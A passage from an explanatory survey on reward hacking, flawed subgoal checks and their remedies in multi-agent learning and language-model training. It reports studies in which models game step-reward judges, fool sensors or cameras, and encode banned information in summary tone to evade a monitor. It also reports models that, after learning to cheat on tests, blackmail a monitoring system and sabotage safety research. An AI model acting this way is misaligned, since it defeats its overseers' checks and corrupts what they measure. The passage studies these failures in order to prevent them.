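In *Accelerating Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Learned Heuristics*, Kurzer, Fechner and Zöllner (2020) trained a neural network to suggest promising actions for every car in a related planner. Some faster methods plan for one car and treat the others' actions as independent of its own, which rules out solutions that need cooperation. The network was meant to save time without ruling out those solutions. Across 15 scenarios with up to 500 search iterations, it raised the share of runs without a collision by about 18 percentage points, but the advantage had almost disappeared by 8,000 iterations.

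In one scenario, a car could merge in front of two others, behind them or between them. The network raised the search's success rate from 37% to 52% with 500 iterations, but lowered it from 97% to 38% with 8,000. A version of the network that could represent three separate groups of actions instead of two succeeded 76% of the time with 500 iterations, but only 42% with 8,000.

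## Unintended behaviour and ways to limit it

A better search can often clear a blocked corridor, but other failures get worse as agents search and learn better, because they come from mistakes in the numbers that guide the agents. A subgoal may have the wrong value, agents may be able to fool the check that a subgoal is complete, or the task reward may leave out something the designer cares about.

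### Three causes in the parts task

A wrong bonus value causes the loop described earlier. With a repeatable bonus of 5 for placing the part, the robots do best by never delivering it. A bonus of 3 avoids this in the original task, but only if the supplier needs a real part to earn it. If a pressure sensor detects the part and the supplier can trigger it by tapping the counter, the supplier can earn the bonus at every step. This is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, while finishing is worth 19.2.

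Suppose the assembler can deliver in one step by crossing an aisle where people walk, or in two steps by going around. The task reward is 20 either way, so crossing is worth 20 and going around is worth 18. The subgoal values and the checks are fine, but the task reward omits the danger to people.

A correct potential would remove the incentive to tap the sensor, because letting go would cancel the gain from pressing it. But a potential can't correct errors in the check that determines the task reward, such as a delivery camera that gives the robots 20 for an empty box. It also doesn't stop the robots from crossing the aisle, because the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, even when that policy is dangerous. The potential of 15 for the mounted part lowers the values of crossing and not crossing equally, to 5 and 3, so crossing is still better by 2.

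Potential-based shaping gives only partial protection against wrong subgoal values. A poor potential can still slow learning, mislead a short search or lead a team to a worse equilibrium. Many systems also use subgoal values in rewards that are not potential-based, so they lack even this protection. One example is the web agent of Wang and colleagues, whose reward depends on an imperfect subgoal checker.

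### Why more optimisation finds more errors

Suppose a planner draws N random plans and carries out the one with the highest score. Most plans are worth between 0 and 20, with all values equally likely, and the planner scores them correctly. But one plan in a thousand causes a false sensor reading and scores 25, although it is worth nothing.

| Plans drawn | Chance of drawing a plan that fools the sensor | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
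|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 18.2 | 18.0 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 20.3 | 17.9 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 23.2 | 7.3 |

At first, searching more plans finds better honest ones, but beyond about 30 plans, the growing risk of choosing a worthless one outweighs this gain. The score keeps rising, so a designer who watches only the score won't notice the problem.

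More search does harm when errors in the score favour particular behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every option still ranks them correctly, so searching further does not make the result worse.

Researchers have measured such curves in language models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, build on a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who used a fixed model as a stand-in for human judges. Its score for the trained model first rose with the square root of K, a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point, and then fell. Aouad and colleagues asked how much improvement a learned reward can support if it comes from M comparisons between pairs of answers. Under simplified assumptions, they proved that

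gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, and it does so slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%.

They tested the prediction by using rewards learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The square root of ln M fitted the peak gains well, but for the smallest model it fitted only slightly better than ln M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990). The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

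Longer training can have the same effect as wider search. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories that a smaller judge preferred. A larger reference judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the stories separately. With one of the smaller judges, which reasoned before answering, the writer's Elo rating, based on pairwise comparisons, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. On the usual Elo scale, the version at the peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the final one.

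With the same kind of judge, a writer with 4 billion parameters peaked around training step 320 and one with 8 billion around step 130. The larger writer may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the ratings alone are not enough to confirm this. A more accurate judge also did not always train a better writer. A partly trained judge that was right 79.2% of the time on a fixed test gave better results than a later version that was right 82.3%.

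### Language models that exploit step rewards

Judges that score every step of a solution are meant to guide a model better than a single final score, but they also give it more to exploit. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only scores from such judges. The score from one judge, which estimated the chance of success after each step, rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With the other judge, which checked for wrong steps, the model learned within 100 training steps to write only a sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no errors, so it received a perfect score of 1.0, while accuracy fell to 0%.

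To find out what the first judge had rewarded, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score on new problems had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The experiment shows that scores can rise without better answers, but the problems were probably too hard for such a small model anyway, so it doesn't show that step rewards ruined a capable model.

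A judge can resist a direct attack and still fail completely in training, as the one that looked for errors did. It had seemed the more robust of the two in an earlier test, in which the researchers searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the best string raised the other judge's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 but slightly lowered the error-seeking judge's.

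Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that different reward formulas led to different exploits.

| What the model received reward for | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Share of correct steps (40%) and final verdict (60%) | Split simple operations into many steps |
| Correct steps, each divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step |
| Final verdict, with no rules about format | Add a different problem that it could solve |
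| Agreement among its own 16 answers | Give the same wrong answer every time |

In one example of the first exploit, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39. If 16 of the 19 steps are correct, the step part of the reward is 0.4 × 16/19 = 0.34. Adding 20 trivial correct steps raises it to 0.4 × 36/39 = 0.37 without improving the solution.

Models that learn to judge can exploit step rewards too. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward for critiques that matched human critiques. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, so the reward for its critiques rose while the reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

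All these experiments trained single models. The evidence from teams comes from simpler agents, such as the chefs that delivered worthless soups and Abboud and Gal's agents that stepped back and forth for reward. This evidence shows that teams exploit faulty rewards, but it doesn't show whether teams of language models do so more or less than single models.

### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

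Learning to cheat on a reward can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026) describe these results in *Shallow Beliefs* and reproduce the main effect with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B.

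Researchers trained models on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted that the models could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They were also more likely to misbehave in unrelated scenarios, such as by using blackmail to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models trained on a version of the problems without these loopholes showed no such increase.

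One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. Models trained this way still cheated, but they scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The Anthropic researchers had found the same result, although another replication, on other models, found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the idea beforehand, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, but after learning to cheat it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents.

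These studies again concern single agents. If the same happens in teams, a badly checked subgoal could cause harm well beyond its own task.

### Which remedy addresses which cause

| Remedy | Wrong subgoal value | Fooled check | Omission from the task reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select by task reward | Rejects policies that chase subgoals | Helps if the task reward has its own check | No help | Extra training and test runs |
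| Fade the shaping out | Removes the incentive by the end, but habits may remain | Same, for checks used only in shaping | No help | Training time after the fade |
| Independent checks | No help | Helps if the checks fail in different ways | No help | More sensors or judges |
| Separate constraints | No help | No help, and constraints need checks too | Helps with harms on the list | Slower work |
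| Approve single steps | Wrong approvals go uncorrected | Removes the reward for preparing a later deception | Helps with harms the overseer foresees | Loss of good plans the overseer doesn't understand |

### Selecting by task reward and fading the shaping out

A designer can train with subgoal rewards and then keep the version that earns the most task reward. In the storytelling experiment, choosing by the reference judge's ratings would have kept the version rated 803 instead of the final one, rated 501. The designer has to save versions during training and test them separately, and choosing from enough of these tests will favour versions that scored well by chance.

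The measure used for selection can itself be flawed. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version began with the same line. The reference judge also clearly preferred stories from writers trained with judges that answered without reasoning, but when Raychev and colleagues used another judge, it preferred those stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Selection also can't reveal what the task reward omits. Abboud and Gal's agents collected plenty of task reward but hardly ever reached their destinations, so selecting by task reward would have kept them.

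Fading gradually reduces the subgoal rewards to zero, as Carroll and colleagues did in the kitchen. Suppose a repeatable bonus for placing the part falls steadily from 5 to 0, and the direct handover is available. Looping is best until the bonus reaches 3.8, about a quarter of the way through the fade. Using the counter is then best until the bonus reaches 1.8, nearly two thirds of the way through. Only after that is the handover best, and robots that have almost stopped exploring by then may never try it.

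Fading out a bonus restores the original incentives, but a team may stay in an equilibrium that the bonus helped it reach, even with unlimited practice. In the door game, a bonus of 12 for the right door leads both agents to go right. After the bonus fades to zero, an agent that goes left alone earns nothing, so both keep going right and earn 5.4 instead of 9.

### Checking subgoals by independent evidence

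If the counter has a camera as well as a sensor, the robots must fool both. Suppose one plan in a thousand fools each device and the errors are unrelated. Then one plan in a million fools both. The chance that a thousand randomly drawn plans include at least one that works falls from 63% with one device to 0.1% with both. The improvement is much smaller if the same trick works on both devices.

Simple rules can also close known loopholes. Rahman and colleagues required each solution to contain exactly one answer and nothing after it. Without these rules, two of their three judges gave nearly perfect scores within 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to almost zero. With the rules, a model trained with the best judge solved 47.4% of problems across six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded only for correct final answers. Checking steps can therefore be worth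 the risk, but the designers had to discover the loopholes first.

The independence of checks matters more than their number. One model learned to make its sixteen answers agree, so they were not sixteen separate pieces of evidence, and its accuracy collapsed after 150 training steps. Majority votes worked better when a separate model cast them before training began. Sixteen checks of each step agreed with human labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Such votes reduce random errors, but not mistakes that the judging model makes every time.

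### Stating constraints separately

Keeping agents out of the dangerous aisle requires a new reward term or a rule. A penalty for crossing has to exceed 2 to make going around better. If the designer can penalise only actual collisions, and one crossing in a hundred causes one, the penalty for each collision has to exceed 200. A ban on entering the aisle avoids this calculation, but bans can create deadlocks when several agents need the same passage.

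*SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) tested separate penalties on teams of up to eight agents in a simulated factory, where each agent carried an item between machines. The agents received a reward of 1 for each finished task and lost 0.1 per step. They also lost 0.2 for using a machine, 0.1 for trying to leave the marked paths, 0.4 for a collision and 1 for moving during an emergency stop.

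With eight agents, the penalties for machines, paths and collisions reduced violations but made the teams slower. Adding the penalties gradually worked better for agents that each learned from their own rewards. They became nearly as compliant as agents that had faced all the penalties from the start, and about as fast as agents that faced none. Teams that learned from a shared reward benefited less, and their learning was sometimes disrupted.

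Most of these violations gave the agents no advantage, so avoiding them didn't conflict with the task. Obeying the emergency stop did conflict with it, because agents that ignored the stop could finish sooner. Six agents that faced all the penalties from the start learned to obey the stop, but they didn't finish their work within the 50-step limit. When the emergency penalty was added later in training, the agents obeyed the stop and still finished in reasonable time.

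Ritz and colleagues wrote their rewards as changes in a potential. If the potential returns to zero at the end of the episode, it cancels every penalty, which must not happen to a penalty meant to change the best policy. In the emergency test, however, they did set the final potential to zero, with no discounting and no other reward. Every policy would have had the same return if the learner had fully counted that last step, so the better behaviour can't follow from the potential theorem.

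### Approving steps without rewarding their consequences

Constraints cover only the harms that someone has listed. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans that nobody foresaw, in which an early step makes a later reward easier to obtain. MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses each action to maximise

immediate reward + overseer's approval of this action

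and ignores all later rewards. The overseer, who may be a person or a model, judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task but doesn't wait to see its results.

Suppose the supplier can spend one step tilting the delivery camera so that the delivery counts twice. For an ordinary learner, tilting first is worth 0.9 × 0.81 × 40 = 29.2, compared with 16.2 for delivering without tilting. Under MONA, if the overseer gives 9 for placing the part and 0 for tilting the camera, the supplier places the part, even if the overseer doesn't know why tilting would increase the reward.

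Farquhar and colleagues first tested this with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing valid tests and then for passing them. With ordinary training, it wrote valid but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

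In a second test, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to approve it using only the summary. The data rewarded decisions based on nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary. For instance, when the researchers changed an applicant's nationality from Welsh to English, the model described the same finances more negatively. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

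An experiment in a simulated grid varied how far ahead an agent optimised. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but it could block a camera with one box and then collect reward for both boxes. It did the task properly with a horizon of one step, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was long enough. When the approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

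MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. For example, the programming model could still copy the expected outputs into its code. MONA also makes errors in subgoal values more serious. If the overseer gives 9 for using the counter and 0 for the direct handover, the robots will keep using the counter, even though it is slower. An ordinary learner that used the same numbers in a potential could eventually correct this, because it also learns from later steps.

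MONA has a further drawback when the overseer can't recognise a good plan. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and suggested better monitoring instead. They expected MONA to become useful when overseers could no longer detect cheating reliably.

All of these tests trained single agents, but one variant resembled a team. The agent wrote a loan summary, a second, fixed model used it to make the decision, and the summary's approval depended on how that decision scored. The agent learned to influence the second model through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the decisions. Similarly, if a supplier's approval depended on what a fixed assembler went on to achieve, the supplier could gain by steering the assembler into a trick that neither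 would have earned approval for alone.
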